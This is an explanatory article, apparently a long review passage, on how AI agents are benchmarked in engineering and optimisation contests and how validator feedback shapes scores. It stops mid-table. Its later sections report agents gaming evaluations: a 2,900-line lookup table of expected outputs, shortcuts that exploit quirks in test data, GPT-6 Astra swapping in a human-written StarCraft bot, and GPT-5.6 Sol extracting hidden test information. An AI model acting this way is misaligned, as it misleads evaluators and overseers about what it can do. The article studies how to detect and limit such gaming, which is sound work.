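Five problems are too few to judge how well agents do in engineering generally. *Frontier-Eng*, published in April 2026, has 47 tasks. Nine are in operations research, and the rest are in fields such as robotics, optics, quantum computing and structural design. In one task, the agent designs a charging schedule for a lithium-ion battery. It starts with a constant current and must charge the cell as fast as possible without breaking limits on voltage, temperature and long-term damage.

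Of the eight models tested, GPT-5.4 performed well most consistently, but all of them left much room for improvement. The benchmark ranks models against one another, and the agents start from designs that work but are often naive. The rankings therefore show which models improve a design most, but a high-ranked model's design may still fall short of a specialist's.

Its more lasting result is that improvements become rarer and smaller as a search continues. The chance that an attempt beats the best so far falls roughly as 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of attempts, and the size of the *k*-th improvement falls roughly as 1/*k*. If both patterns held exactly, starting with an improvement at the first attempt, an agent would make on average about five improvements in 100 attempts and between seven and eight in 1,000. The total gain from 1,000 attempts would be only about 15 per cent larger than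 from 100. The researchers also found that running several searches in parallel adds variety, but that with a fixed budget the hard improvements still depend on long sequences of attempts.

FrontierOR compares agents with Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, on 180 problems from operations research papers, with up to ten million variables and constraints. *The FrontierOR Challenge* (Wang, Hajek and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest result, in which the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched Gurobi on 39 per cent of the large instances. To count as a match, a program had to come within 1 per cent of Gurobi's objective value, or beat it, and take no longer than Gurobi. A program that found a better answer but took longer would not count.

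The test was also severe because the model wrote one program per problem and could correct it only if it crashed, without the 50 rounds of feedback used in Lv and colleagues' study. However, its programs were allowed to call Gurobi, the solver used as the reference. Gurobi is a demanding but imperfect reference, since it fails to reach a proven optimum within an hour on 46 per cent of the large instances.

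### The FrontierOR Challenge

The same group has turned the benchmark into a public competition that will test complete agents. Registration closes on 27 December 2026. The organisers will release 60 problems in four weekly rounds of 15 from 4 to 31 January 2027, and finalists will then face new problems from outside the benchmark from 8 to 14 February.

In the main track, teams submit a Python program for each problem. The organisers run it on hidden instances with two virtual processors, 4 GB of memory, no network access and only open-source software. The program has ten seconds, one minute or five minutes per instance, depending on the problem. In a separate track, teams download each instance, solve it on their own machines with any software, and upload the solution within the same limit plus one minute.

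When a lower objective is better, a program's score on an instance is the reference value divided by the program's value, up to a maximum of 2. On a small practice instance with a reference of 64, a program that reaches 111 scores 64 / 111, or 0.58. Invalid and missing answers score zero. Each team can submit once a day, and only its best single submission counts in each round, so a team's best routing and scheduling programs must be in the same submission for both to count. Prizes total $21,000, with $10,000 for the winner.

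Spending January perfecting one algorithm would earn a team at most one sixtieth of the qualifying score, so the scoring favours agents that do reasonably well on everything. However, teams submit only the finished programs during qualification, and people could have written parts of them. Finalists in the main track must also submit the source code of the agent system that produced their programs.

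### Open problems closed in half an hour

The results so far suggest specialists are still ahead on hard industrial problems, but *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization* (Rybin, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. For this note, dated 23 November, Dmitry Rybin gave the model ten open problems from MIPLIB, a library researchers have used since 1992 to compare solvers for mixed-integer programs. These programs have linear objectives and constraints, and some of their variables must be whole numbers. They can represent scheduling, packing and routing problems.

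A problem of this kind stays open until someone finds a solution and proves that no better one exists. If the cheapest known plan costs 500 and the best proof shows only that every plan costs at least 480, the optimum could be anywhere from 480 to 500. Rybin asked the model to close this gap by finding better solutions and proving tighter bounds, and to design specialised algorithms for each problem. One agent worked on each problem, for about 30 minutes on average.

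Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves mathematical optimization challenges* (2026) reports that the model proved optimality for three of the MIPLIB problems in 11 to 34 minutes. For one of them, conventional software took 11 hours to find the best solution in 2019, and the agent took 20 minutes to prove that it could not be improved. For comparison, MIPLIB's change log has a 2024 entry for a new optimal solution to one instance. Rybin also reports that the model fully solved ten open problems from SDPLIB, a library for another type of optimisation, and handled problems with millions of variables. The model could search the internet, and in a few cases the optimal solution was already in the literature.

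According to Rybin, Anthropic had reported similar MIPLIB results about two weeks earlier, using 300 agents running Claude Fable 5.2. Rybin concludes from the new results that one agent is enough. That may be right, but it's unclear from the note whether the two tests used the same problems.

### Solving one instance and writing a solver

Rybin's results and those of Lv and colleagues are compatible because the agents were doing different jobs. Suppose an instance asks for the smallest number of lorries that can make a set of deliveries. A conventional solver has found a plan with 42 lorries and proved that at least 41 are necessary. An agent studies the data and notices that every route needs exactly two lorries. The total must therefore be even, which rules out 41 and proves that 42 is the minimum. The proof is valid for this instance, but it may not work for next week's deliveries, which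 could include a route that needs three lorries.

An agent working on one instance can look for accidental patterns in its data. It can try 20 ideas and submit the only one that works. A solver has to be finished before the new data arrives. It then gets a fixed time for each instance, and its score is an average that includes its failures.

Rybin's test also used only open problems, which by definition existing solvers have failed to solve, so it shows those solvers at their worst. MIPLIB has a separate benchmark set of 240 instances that existing programs can solve, and the test doesn't show how the agent would do on those. The claim that one agent outperforms all human-designed software is therefore well supported only for problems that such software had failed to solve.

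A company that makes one large plan a week might not need a general solver, because it could run an agent each time. Rybin's agent took about half an hour for each problem, while the glass-cutting solvers in the ROADEF study had an hour for each order. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of each run, which Rybin does not report, and on how often the agent fails to produce a valid plan. Half an hour would be too slow for the FrontierOR Challenge, which has a five-minute limit, or for a factory that needs a new plan every few minutes. No one appears to have run GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 as agents on the ROADEF problems, or had these models write solvers for them.

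In one experiment, Rybin gave the model a small neural network for classifying photographs and asked it to minimise the network's error on a fixed set of images, without describing this as training. The resulting network classified all of those images correctly, but it was right on only about 70 per cent of photographs it had not seen, compared with 85 per cent for a network trained in the usual way.

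## How does the validator's feedback shape the result?

An agent can only work to improve the score it sees, but a different score may decide the contest. The two scores were far apart for Rybin's photograph classifier. The size of the gap depends on what the agent learns from each test, how often it can test, and whether the final score comes from the same data as the tests.

### What an agent can do with each kind of feedback

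Suppose that in the delivery round with the café, the agent submits the order A, B, C, which gets the bread to the café four minutes late. The table lists replies the validator could give, from least to most informative.

| Reply | What the agent can do with it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Write its own validator from the problem statement and hope that the two agree |
| "Rejected" | Try other orders until one passes |
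| A score (none for this round, −29 for the valid 29 km round) | Compare two valid rounds and keep the better one |
| "Customer B: arrived 9:24, limit 9:20" | Move B earlier in the round |
| The validator's code | Run the check as often as it likes, and read any test data stored with it |

An agent can learn a lot from yes-or-no replies if it can ask often. Suppose the problem statement left out the café's deadline, and the agent knew only that it fell between 9:00 and 9:30. By testing arrival times and halving the range each time, the agent could find the deadline to within a minute in five tests. If the validator returns a score, the agent can make a change, keep it if the score improves, and repeat, without understanding why the change worked. An error message helps the agent fix mistakes faster but doesn't show it how to shorten the round, so most validators also return a score.

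In *Where Autonomy Belongs*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that the validator's code can reveal the exact definition of the task and the scoring rule, which helps on any instance. It can also reveal the list of test cases, which an agent can fit without getting better at anything else.

### The luckiest of 50 programs

Suppose an agent has written 50 equally good programs for the delivery problem with 200 customers, and each would average 1,000 points over every possible day's orders. The agent tests them on 25 practice instances. Scores vary from instance to instance with a standard deviation of 100 points, so an average over 25 instances is typically off by 100/√25 = 20 points (the standard error).

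Some of the programs score above 1,000 by luck, and the agent picks the highest. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of 50 scores is on average about 2.25 standard errors too high. The agent therefore reports about 1,045 points for a program that will score about 1,000 on new instances.

In general, if σ is the standard deviation between instances and *m* the number of instances tested, the best-looking of *k* equally good programs overstates its true score by

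c × σ/√m

where the multiplier *c* depends only on *k*:

| Programs compared | 2 | 8 | 50 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier *c* | 0.56 | 1.42 | 2.25 | 3.24 |

The multiplier grows slowly with the number of programs compared, so comparing fewer programs reduces the error only slowly. Going from 50 programs to 8 removes a little over a third of the error, while testing each program on four times as many instances halves it.

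This calculation assumes that each program's error is independent. If the agent tests every program on the same instances, the programs share part of the error. A day with widely scattered customers, for example, lowers every score without affecting which program wins. σ should therefore measure only how differently the programs respond to the same day, which makes the problem smaller. But agents usually revise the current winner instead of writing 50 unrelated programs. The revision keeps most of the winner's behaviour, including its luck on those 25 instances, so each round of selection can add more luck to the score.

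### Where the reported score is the result

None of this affects a GTOC team that uploads 50 trajectory files. The validator recomputes each mission from published data and always gives the same file the same score, so the highest-scoring file is the best of the 50. The team can also fit its answer to the data as closely as it likes, because files are scored only on that data.

The same action can therefore be sensible in one contest and useless in another. Many solvers make random choices determined by a starting number called a seed. When the contest judges a single answer, it is good practice to run such a solver with 50 seeds and upload the best result. But choosing the seed that did best on 25 practice instances barely improves results on later instances.

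Contests that measure speed fall in between, since the data may be fixed but timings vary from run to run. In *Accelerate Bench*, Liu and colleagues timed the unmodified programs against themselves, once per task, and got results between 0.923 and 1.017 times the original speed. If an agent sees a 3 per cent improvement after one timing, the program may be no faster. They also followed 31 runs from an earlier version of the benchmark, in which agents had mostly timed each candidate once. Of 70 revisions from one correct program to the next, 36 were faster than the previous program, and only 26 set a new best.

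### Public tests and held-out instances

The usual remedy is to develop the program on public instances and score the final version on held-out ones, as Lv and colleagues did. Because the agent never used held-out scores to choose anything, the selection error doesn't affect the published result.

This corrects the published score but not the agent's choice of program. In the example above, the choice doesn't matter because all 50 programs are equally good. If some are better than others, the agent may still submit a lucky program and discard a better one. To reduce this risk, it can set aside some of its own practice instances, develop on the rest, and use the reserved ones only to choose among a few finalists.

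*Accelerate Bench* puts this division into practice. For eight hours, an agent can call a public test as often as it likes. The test rebuilds the program, typically runs it on two inputs, and reports whether the output is correct, how long the run took, or which step failed. The agent never sees the checking code. Afterwards a private verifier rebuilds the program and runs it on inputs of the same kind, typically four of them. These are often larger, or the verifier draws them afresh for each evaluation. In a simulation of air flowing around a wing, for instance, they have other air speeds and wing angles. If the original program takes time *B* and the new one takes *T*, the reward is

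max(0, 1 − T/B)

for a correct program and zero for an incorrect one. Cutting a run from 100 seconds to 40 earns 0.6.

In November 2026, 472 of 512 final programs from 16 agents passed the private checks, so the public test was enough to get most programs right on data the agents had not seen. The agents' average rewards ranged from 25.5 to 67.4 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code scored highest. These figures don't measure how much of the speed seen in public tests carried over to the private inputs. Scoring the same programs again moved an agent's average by about 1.5 points. Fresh runs of GPT-6 Astra and Hy4-Preview varied more, with standard deviations of 2.5 and 4.4 points. The two-point difference between GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra is therefore too small to rank them.

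### What MLE-bench lost by choosing on validation scores

The data-science contests in MLE-bench hide the test data completely. *MARS* (2026), a paper on an agent for such contests, explains that the agent must therefore search for the program with the best test score by maximising the score on validation data, which it often has to split off from the training data.

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, measured how much the medal rate suffers when agents choose their final program by its validation score. They ran agents on 22 of the contests for up to 24 hours each, mainly with the model DeepSeek R1. The agents scored each program by five-fold cross-validation, which divides the training data into five parts, trains the program on four, scores it on the fifth, and averages the results over all five arrangements. The best agent won a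 medal in 47.7 per cent of its attempts. Choosing the final program by test score instead, from all those each agent had written, would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the search method.

The gain of 9 to 13 points is an upper limit on what a better selection rule could have recovered. Part of it was never available to any agent, because choosing the best of many programs by test score also favours programs that were lucky on the test data.

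Toledo and colleagues called the problem overfitting, meaning that the agents had adapted to their validation data. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, attributes it to a more ordinary cause. The team ran an agent with Gemini 3.0 Pro on 30 MLE-bench contests for 72 hours, three times each. In one version, the agent chose how to measure its own programs. In the other, a separate process held 10 per cent of the labelled data for scoring the search and another 10 per cent for the final choice. Both sets stayed the same throughout, and the agent saw only the scores from the first. The table gives the agent's average position on the human leaderboards, where 100 means first place.

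| Who measures the programs | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| A separate process with fixed data | 71.8 | 76.0 |

(The text of the study gives slightly smaller gains than its table, 13.0 and 18.4 points instead of 15.0 and 19.7.)

The self-measuring agent gained nothing from two more days of work. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the main cause was noise, rather than adaptation to the validation data. The data split changed each time, so a mediocre program could win on an easy split. Faulty evaluation code also sometimes reported a perfect score whatever the data, and the search then built on a worthless program. Adaptation should also have hurt the other version when it chose its final program by the score it had been maximising for three days. But choosing by that score gave almost the same result as choosing by the untouched data,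 and choosing by test score would have gained only about four more points.

That seems plausible, but the second version differed in several ways at once, so the experiment can't separate the effect of fixing the data from that of not letting the agent do the measuring. Either way, an official validator that scores every candidate on the same practice instances already prevents most of this trouble.

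### Fewer calls, coarser scores and the Ladder

Organisers can also limit how often the agent tests. *VeRO* allowed eight evaluations per run in its main experiments and usually then selected the version with the best validation score. Such a limit reduces selection error only modestly, as the multipliers show, but it stops an agent from probing a hidden test set thousands of times.

Another approach is to make each reply less precise. If a validator rounds scores to the nearest ten points, the agent can't tell 1,003 from 1,004, and differences of that size are mostly luck anyway. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt built a stricter rule on this idea in 2015, for the leaderboards of machine-learning contests. They called it the Ladder. The validator compares each new score with the best one published so far. If the new score is higher by more than a set margin, the validator publishes it, rounded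 to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old one. With a margin of 10 points:

| Submission | Measured score | Lead over the published best | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,003 | – | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,007 | 7 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1,013 | 13 | 1,010 |
| 4 | 1,018 | 8 | 1,010 |
| 5 | 1,034 | 24 | 1,030 |

After submission 4, the agent can't tell whether its latest program was slightly better than the one before or a complete failure, because it would see 1,010 in both cases. This stops it from accumulating small gains that may be luck. The margin has to be large enough for the noise. With a standard error of 2.5 points, the luckiest of 50 equally good programs looks about 6 points too good, which a margin of 10 will usually cover. With a standard error of 20, it looks 45 points too good, and the Ladder will publish improvements that aren't real.

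A wide margin also hides real progress. Kimi K3 reduced the glass-cutting champion's waste from 5.34 to 5.19 per cent, and a Ladder with a margin of 0.2 percentage points would have shown no change.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, reduced the reply even further, to a single bit indicating whether the new model is better than the best so far. They had agents based on Claude Opus develop models for eight machine-learning datasets, with three runs under each kind of feedback. On all eight, agents with one-bit replies did as well on held-out data as agents that saw full scores, or slightly better.

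One can also prove a limit on how misleading the hidden data can be under this rule, by counting. Suppose the agent may test 50 models and stops after seven improvements. The first model always counts as an improvement, so the only thing the replies reveal is when the other six came. There are about 14 million possibilities. For given training data and random choices, the agent can therefore arrive at no more than 14 million different models at that stage. If *N* is this number, *n* the number of validation examples and δ the accepted risk of error, the measured accuracy of all *N* models lies within

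√(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

of their true accuracy, with probability at least 1 − δ. Since *N* appears inside a logarithm, even 14 million possibilities do little damage. With 5,000 validation examples and an overall risk of 5 per cent, shared equally among the seven improvements, the limit is 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh.

With 50 examples instead of 5,000, the same formula gives 47 percentage points, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. Engineering contests often have few practice instances (the glass-cutting agents had 15), so this proof is of little use to them. The experimental result may not apply to these contests either. Bertran and colleagues suggest that one bit was enough because their agents were often choosing between quite different strategies with large effects. Late in an optimisation contest, the remaining gains are small, and an agent needs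 to know which of two changes helped more.

### When the agent can read the validator

Ai and colleagues tested how access to the validator's code affects scores. In their task, Signal Processing, agents write a program that filters noise out of signals, and the validator's code includes a fixed set of test signals. They ran three coding-agent systems, each three times with the validator's code readable and three times with it protected. The systems were CORAL-1, which has one agent; CORAL-4, which has four; and EvoTrias, the researchers' own system, in which a separate program directs the search. The researchers scored the finished programs on the original signals, on new signals of the same kinds, and on signals with different characteristics.

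| System | Validator's code | Original signals | New, same kinds | New, different kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL-1 | readable | 0.793 | 0.750 | 0.705 |
| CORAL-1 | protected | 0.664 | 0.646 | 0.639 |
| CORAL-4 | readable | 0.789 | 0.756 | 0.711 |
| CORAL-4 | protected | 0.708 | 0.716 | 0.731 |
| EvoTrias | readable | 0.803 | 0.745 | 0.721 |
| EvoTrias | protected | 0.733 | 0.732 | 0.741 |

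On the original signals, reading the code added 0.093 on average. The gain fell to about 0.052 on new signals of the same kinds and to 0.009 on signals of different kinds. A contest that scored these programs on the original signals would therefore have overrated the agents that could read its code.

The systems differed in ways the averages don't show. CORAL-1 did better everywhere with the code, gaining 0.066 even on unfamiliar signals, where CORAL-4 and EvoTrias each lost 0.020. Perhaps CORAL-1, as a single agent, had more to learn from the scoring rule. These figures are shaky because each setting had only three runs. In another experiment in the same study, CORAL-1's scores on this task had a standard deviation of about 0.06, so its gain and CORAL-4's small loss could both be chance. The shrinking advantage is more convincing because it appears in all three systems.

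Ai and colleagues repeated the comparison on a problem that calls for a single answer, packing 26 circles into a fixed shape. Reading the validator changed the score by less than 1 per cent. The task has no unseen instances, so a packing that scores better is a better solution.

Access to the data matters most when an agent is under pressure to use it. In a separate experiment, Bertran and colleagues let agents read the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score, whatever it took. For several tasks, they also used smaller or deliberately faulty datasets. Of the 102 points where an agent reported a new best, 38 had a validation result more than 10 per cent better than the held-out result.

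To detect inflated results, the researchers condensed the agent's strategy into a description of at most 128 tokens and gave it to a new agent that could not see the validation data. A description that short can convey a sound idea for a model but not hundreds of memorised answers. If the new agent fell more than 5 per cent short of the reported result, they flagged the result as suspect. The method caught all 38 inflated results and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64.

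### Spending the budget on search or on checking

An agent with a limited number of evaluations has to divide them between rechecking old programs and trying new ones. Suppose it can run 1,500 tests, each of one program on one instance. Scores vary between instances with a standard deviation of 100 points, as before, but this time the programs' true averages also differ, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The agent picks the program with the highest measured average. The table shows how far ahead of the average program it appears to be, and how far ahead it really is.

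| Programs tried | Instances for each | Apparent lead | True lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 300 | 13 | 10.1 |
| 15 | 100 | 25 | 12.3 |
| 30 | 50 | 35 | 11.8 |
| 75 | 20 | 59 | 9.8 |

The apparent lead keeps growing as the agent tries more programs, but the true lead peaks at around 15 programs and then falls. An agent that judges its method by the highest number it has seen will test too many programs too briefly.

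Borthwick, Ash and Galczak (2026), in *RoboPhD*, go further and argue for using every evaluation in the search. They compared three systems that repeatedly revise a program, each with 1,500 evaluations. GEPA and Autoresearch reserve a validation set for deciding which versions to keep, while RoboPhD has none. In each round, RoboPhD runs three programs on the same 20 randomly drawn training examples, then a language model reads a detailed report of the errors and writes a new program. The next round uses a new draw, so no program can benefit for long from one lucky set.

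Twenty examples are far too few to identify the best program reliably. Borthwick and colleagues calculate that among programs with true accuracies of 70, 69 and 68 per cent, the best one comes first in only 45 per cent of rounds. That figure seems to include shared first places. If ties were broken at random, it would be nearer 38 per cent, barely above the 33 per cent expected by chance. RoboPhD therefore combines the results of many rounds using Elo ratings, the system used to rate chess players. When two programs with equal ratings are compared, the winner takes 16 points from the loser, and an unexpected win moves more points than an expected one. In a simulation with 30 rounds of 20 examples, the best of the three programs finished with the highest rating 47 per cent of the time.

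The final scores come from separate test data:

| Task | RoboPhD | GEPA | Autoresearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles, % correct | 65.8 | 58.5 | 54.2 |
| Database queries, % correct | 64.5 | 60.4 | 60.7 |
| Questions on financial reports, % correct | 50.4 | 40.0 | 48.2 |
| Cloud scheduling, cost (lower is better) | 90.7 | 89.3 | 87.6 |

RoboPhD won three of the four tasks but came last in cloud scheduling, the only one that resembles an engineering competition. In that task, a program decides when to rent cheap computers that may become unavailable at any moment and when to pay for reliable ones, so that a job finishes by its deadline. Borthwick and colleagues suggest that small adjustments to a short program help more in this task than trying a variety of designs.

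It's also unclear how much of RoboPhD's success comes from doing without validation, because RoboPhD gives each new program a trial and a revision before the program competes. Without this step, its score on the financial questions fell from 50.4 to 41.2 per cent, below Autoresearch's score.

A simpler comparison in the same study supports the general point better. Borthwick and colleagues ran GEPA and Autoresearch on each task with 200 validation examples and again with 100. The smaller set gave a better test score in all eight comparisons. With it, GEPA tried about 13 programs instead of 7. This suggests that 200 examples were too many for a budget of 1,500, but it doesn't show that using none would be best.

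### The cost of hiding too much

If the validator's replies are too sparse, agents fail for reasons unrelated to the quality of their designs. No agent could have guessed from the word "rejected" that stray line endings were crashing the GTOC 12 validator. Numerical tolerances cause subtler failures. In one *Accelerate Bench* task, a program called SIESTA gave different results for 662 of 868 values after a compiler option adapted it to the processor, even though its equations were the same. The processor had combined a multiplication and an addition into one operation, which rounds once instead of twice. Switching this feature off made the values agree again. An agent that learns only that its output is wrong might spend hours looking for a mistake in the physics.

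Rejected files can reverse a ranking. Suppose one agent designs routes worth 0.8 but gets only half of them accepted, while another designs routes worth 0.5 and gets 90 per cent accepted. If every rejected file scores zero, the second agent wins with an average of 0.45 to 0.40, despite designing worse routes. That's fair if the organisers want to test whether an agent can follow a specification, but if they want to test engineering, they should at least report the acceptance rate separately from the quality of the accepted answers.

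Organisers mainly need to keep the test data secret, and can be open about almost everything else. Even the protected version of EvoTrias gave its agents the objective, the constraints, the meaning of each measurement and the time limits. A public validator can also give full error messages on practice instances without revealing anything about the held-out ones.

Organisers should also test the validator, since agents may submit correct answers that look nothing like the example solution. Liu and colleagues used 14 prepared programs to test the checks on two of their tasks. The checks accepted every valid program and rejected all eight invalid ones, including four that had passed tests of their individual parts.

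When a contest asks for a single answer on public data, the organisers have little reason to hide the validator. A GTOC 12 team that ran the published validator code a thousand times gained only a file that was certain to pass.

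## When is a high score not a real solution?

An *exploit* is a way to get a high score without solving the problem the organisers meant to set. This could happen in three ways in the delivery round with the café.

- **The validator has a gap.** Suppose it reads the arrival times from the agent's file instead of calculating them from the distances. An agent that writes 9:20 next to the café gets the 24 km round accepted, although the bread arrives at 9:24.
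- **The answer fits only the visible tests.** An agent that should write a program for any day's orders could store a good round for each practice day and look up the right one.
- **The answer is someone else's work.** The agent could submit a rival's program. The program may be excellent, but the score then measures the rival.

A program that does well on a few practice instances by luck also gets an inflated score, but it is still an attempt to solve the problem.

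### Passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, May 2026) measures how far visible tests can overstate a program's quality. Its 30 programming tasks range from a parser for the JSON data format, about 1,500 lines long in the reference version, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The tasks are pass/fail, but the agent works to raise the share of visible tests it passes, much as it would try to improve an objective.

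Each task has a written specification and, on average, 59 visible tests that check one feature at a time. Another 93 hidden tests combine the same features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in a single query. The researchers then calculate

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The study tested Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several other models, including versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen. It combined these agents with three search methods: AIDE's tree of programs, a single chain of revisions, and a chain that stores its best version. The roughly 2,000 runs cost $38,904.

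Almost every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but the hidden results varied widely. The largest gap between visible and hidden scores was 21 percentage points on tasks of under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks of over 25,000 lines. The gap that one run in ten exceeds grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in task length. The abstract gives 28 points and applies the figure to the gap in general. Length explains only about a fifth of the variation, and some short tasks also went badly.

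Stronger models tended to have smaller gaps because they passed more of the hidden tests. But Claude Code with Opus 4.6 still had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points with all three search methods.

The worst case came from a task to write a compiler for the C language. Codex wrote a program that looked up the expected output of each visible test program in a 2,900-line table. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. AIDE compares programs only by their visible score, so it chose the one with the table.

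Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from a join.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", the usual term for raising a measured score without achieving the goal behind it. That seems too broad. The hidden tests are harder, so an unfinished program written without cheating will also have a gap, as the genuine compiler did. The gap is a good measure of how far the visible tests overrate a program, but it doesn't show how often agents cheat.

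Adding combined features to the visible tests had mixed results. The gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the compiler task grew by 25 points. On several other tasks the gap barely changed, which suggests that the agents found the combinations hard to build even when they could see the tests.

### Programs that run faster than they should

In *Omokage* (November 2026), Zhang, Wu and colleagues hid more from the agents and also examined how they worked. They had 28 models convert 30 small numerical programs, called kernels, to run as fast as possible on Nvidia graphics processors. The agents had no network access and could not see the evaluation code, the private test instances or one another's work.

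A fixed script, with no language model involved, checked each finished program for correctness and speed. A different model from the one under test then read the agent's *trace*, the record of its messages, commands and results, to look for bugs and changes to the algorithm. The reviewing model ran no code, so another agent tried to reproduce each suspected bug by running the program.

The researchers also used the hardware's capacity to calculate a minimum running time for each kernel. If a processor can do 75 trillion operations a second and the standard method needs 150 trillion, the program should take at least two seconds. A program that finishes in one second either does less work than the standard method, uses a faster part of the processor, or doesn't solve the problem. The researchers inspected every program that ran faster than the calculated minimum.

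In an earlier round, this exposed shortcuts on two kernels. One kernel finds the shortest distance between every pair of points in a network. The researchers had generated the links at random, and each point happened to have about 25 links of length zero. These connected the whole network, so every shortest distance was zero. Four models exploited this and reached 24 to 78 times the speed limit.

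The other kernel solves systems of equations. Its test data had a special property, which the task description mentioned. Five models switched to a method that is very fast on such data but slows down or fails on other data. They reached up to 54 times the limit.

Zhang and colleagues classed both as reward hacking. They replaced the random network with measured internet delays and the special equations with general ones, then reran all the agents. Only one new program for either kernel beat the limit, and it did so legitimately, by using less precise arithmetic for part of the work.

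The shortcut for the equations is a debatable case, because engineers often choose a method to suit a known property of their data. Zhang and colleagues accepted some equally drastic changes to other kernels. On one kernel that simulates a process over 239 time steps, eight programs replaced all the steps with a single calculation. On another, Google's Gemini 4 Neon used a similar idea to reach 201 times the limit. The researchers counted these changes as real improvements because the changes rely on the kernel's mathematics and work for any input. They add that a practical application may need the intermediate steps and gain much less.

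Reading the traces also revealed faults that the private tests had missed. The reader reported 77 possible bugs in 67 programs that had passed, and the other agent reproduced 56 of them. The researchers then failed 28 programs, half for wrong results and half for errors such as crashes and hangs. Of the 38 programs that the reader's reports suggested had a new algorithm, 13 were false alarms. Claude Code, Codex and Google's Antigravity do not release the model's reasoning, so their traces show what the agent did but not necessarily why.

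### When agents copy from the leaderboard

In 2026 OpenAI ran Parameter Golf, an eight-week contest to train a small language model to predict held-out text as accurately as possible. The model and its training code had to fit into 16 MB, and training could take no more than ten minutes on eight H100 processors. More than 1,000 people made over 2,000 submissions. The vast majority mentioned using coding agents, according to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*.

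Some submissions broke the contest's guidelines and got unusually good scores. Other entrants' agents sometimes copied the ideas in these submissions and kept developing them. Entrants submitted their work through GitHub, where others could build on it, so good ideas spread in the same way. If an invalid entry stays on such a leaderboard for a few days, many other entrants can waste time building on it.

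Many submissions made small changes to the leading ones, so it was hard to say who deserved credit. OpenAI praises one entry as a strong example of careful work for combining improvements from two earlier submissions and "likely" a third, which means even the organisers weren't sure where everything in it came from. The contest allowed this kind of borrowing.

At times several hundred submissions arrived in a day, more than the staff could read, so OpenAI built a Codex-based screening program to flag submissions for people to check. The judges also reproduced every entry on the record leaderboard. Some valid entries still needed careful thought. In one, the model kept learning from the test text, but only from passages it had already been scored on. Learning from a passage before being scored on it would have given the model the answers in advance.

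OpenAI explains why review had to change. It does not say how many submissions were invalid or how many of those the screening program missed, so its account does not show how well the new system worked.

### The borrowed StarCraft bot

StarSkirmish is a fan-made contest in which each language model has an hour to write a bot that plays the strategy game *StarCraft: Brood War*. On 2 October 2026, GPT-6 Astra faced Claude Opus 5.5 and a human-written bot called Pluto. Astra's bot was struggling. According to *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (Kotzer, 2026), Astra then downloaded Stardust, one of the best human-written bots, and ran it in place of its own. The organiser, Kai McPheeters, restored Astra's earlier code and let it continue.

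IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Tried to Win at StarCraft* (2026) describes a debate over whether Astra's attempt to swap its bot for a human-written one was cheating, problem-solving or an unexpected way of pursuing the objective. Kotzer calls it cheating. Kicevski (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Tried to Replace Its StarCraft Bot With a Human-Written Rival*, points out that the task was to build a bot, not to import a finished one. In Astra's defence, programmers routinely reuse other people's code, and Parameter Golf rewarded entrants for doing so.

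Stardust's results would not have measured how well Astra writes bots. Stardust's licence also forbids entering modified copies in StarCraft AI competitions without the author's written consent. The author added this condition after human entrants flooded tournaments in 2018 with slightly altered copies of an earlier bot.

McPheeters said a few hours later that Astra could now beat top bots. But posts from two days after the incident, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026), put Astra's record at 0–1000.

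### How the counting rule decides the result

Once organisers find an exploit, they have to decide how to score it. The June report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, showed how much this decision can matter.

METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. From the results, METR estimates a *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need, not how long the model works.

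METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In some runs the model extracted information about hidden tests, and in another task it obtained hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

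| Detected cheating counts as | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| No result (left out) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | not given |

The widely reported jump from about 11 to about 270 hours is therefore accurate. However, METR regards none of the three figures as robust, and the highest is far outside the range that its tasks can measure reliably. Based partly on other benchmark scores, METR thought the model was not significantly ahead of the best other models at the time. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, and METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

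A small example shows where such differences come from. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks of each length:

| Task length | Solved honestly | Exploited | Failed |
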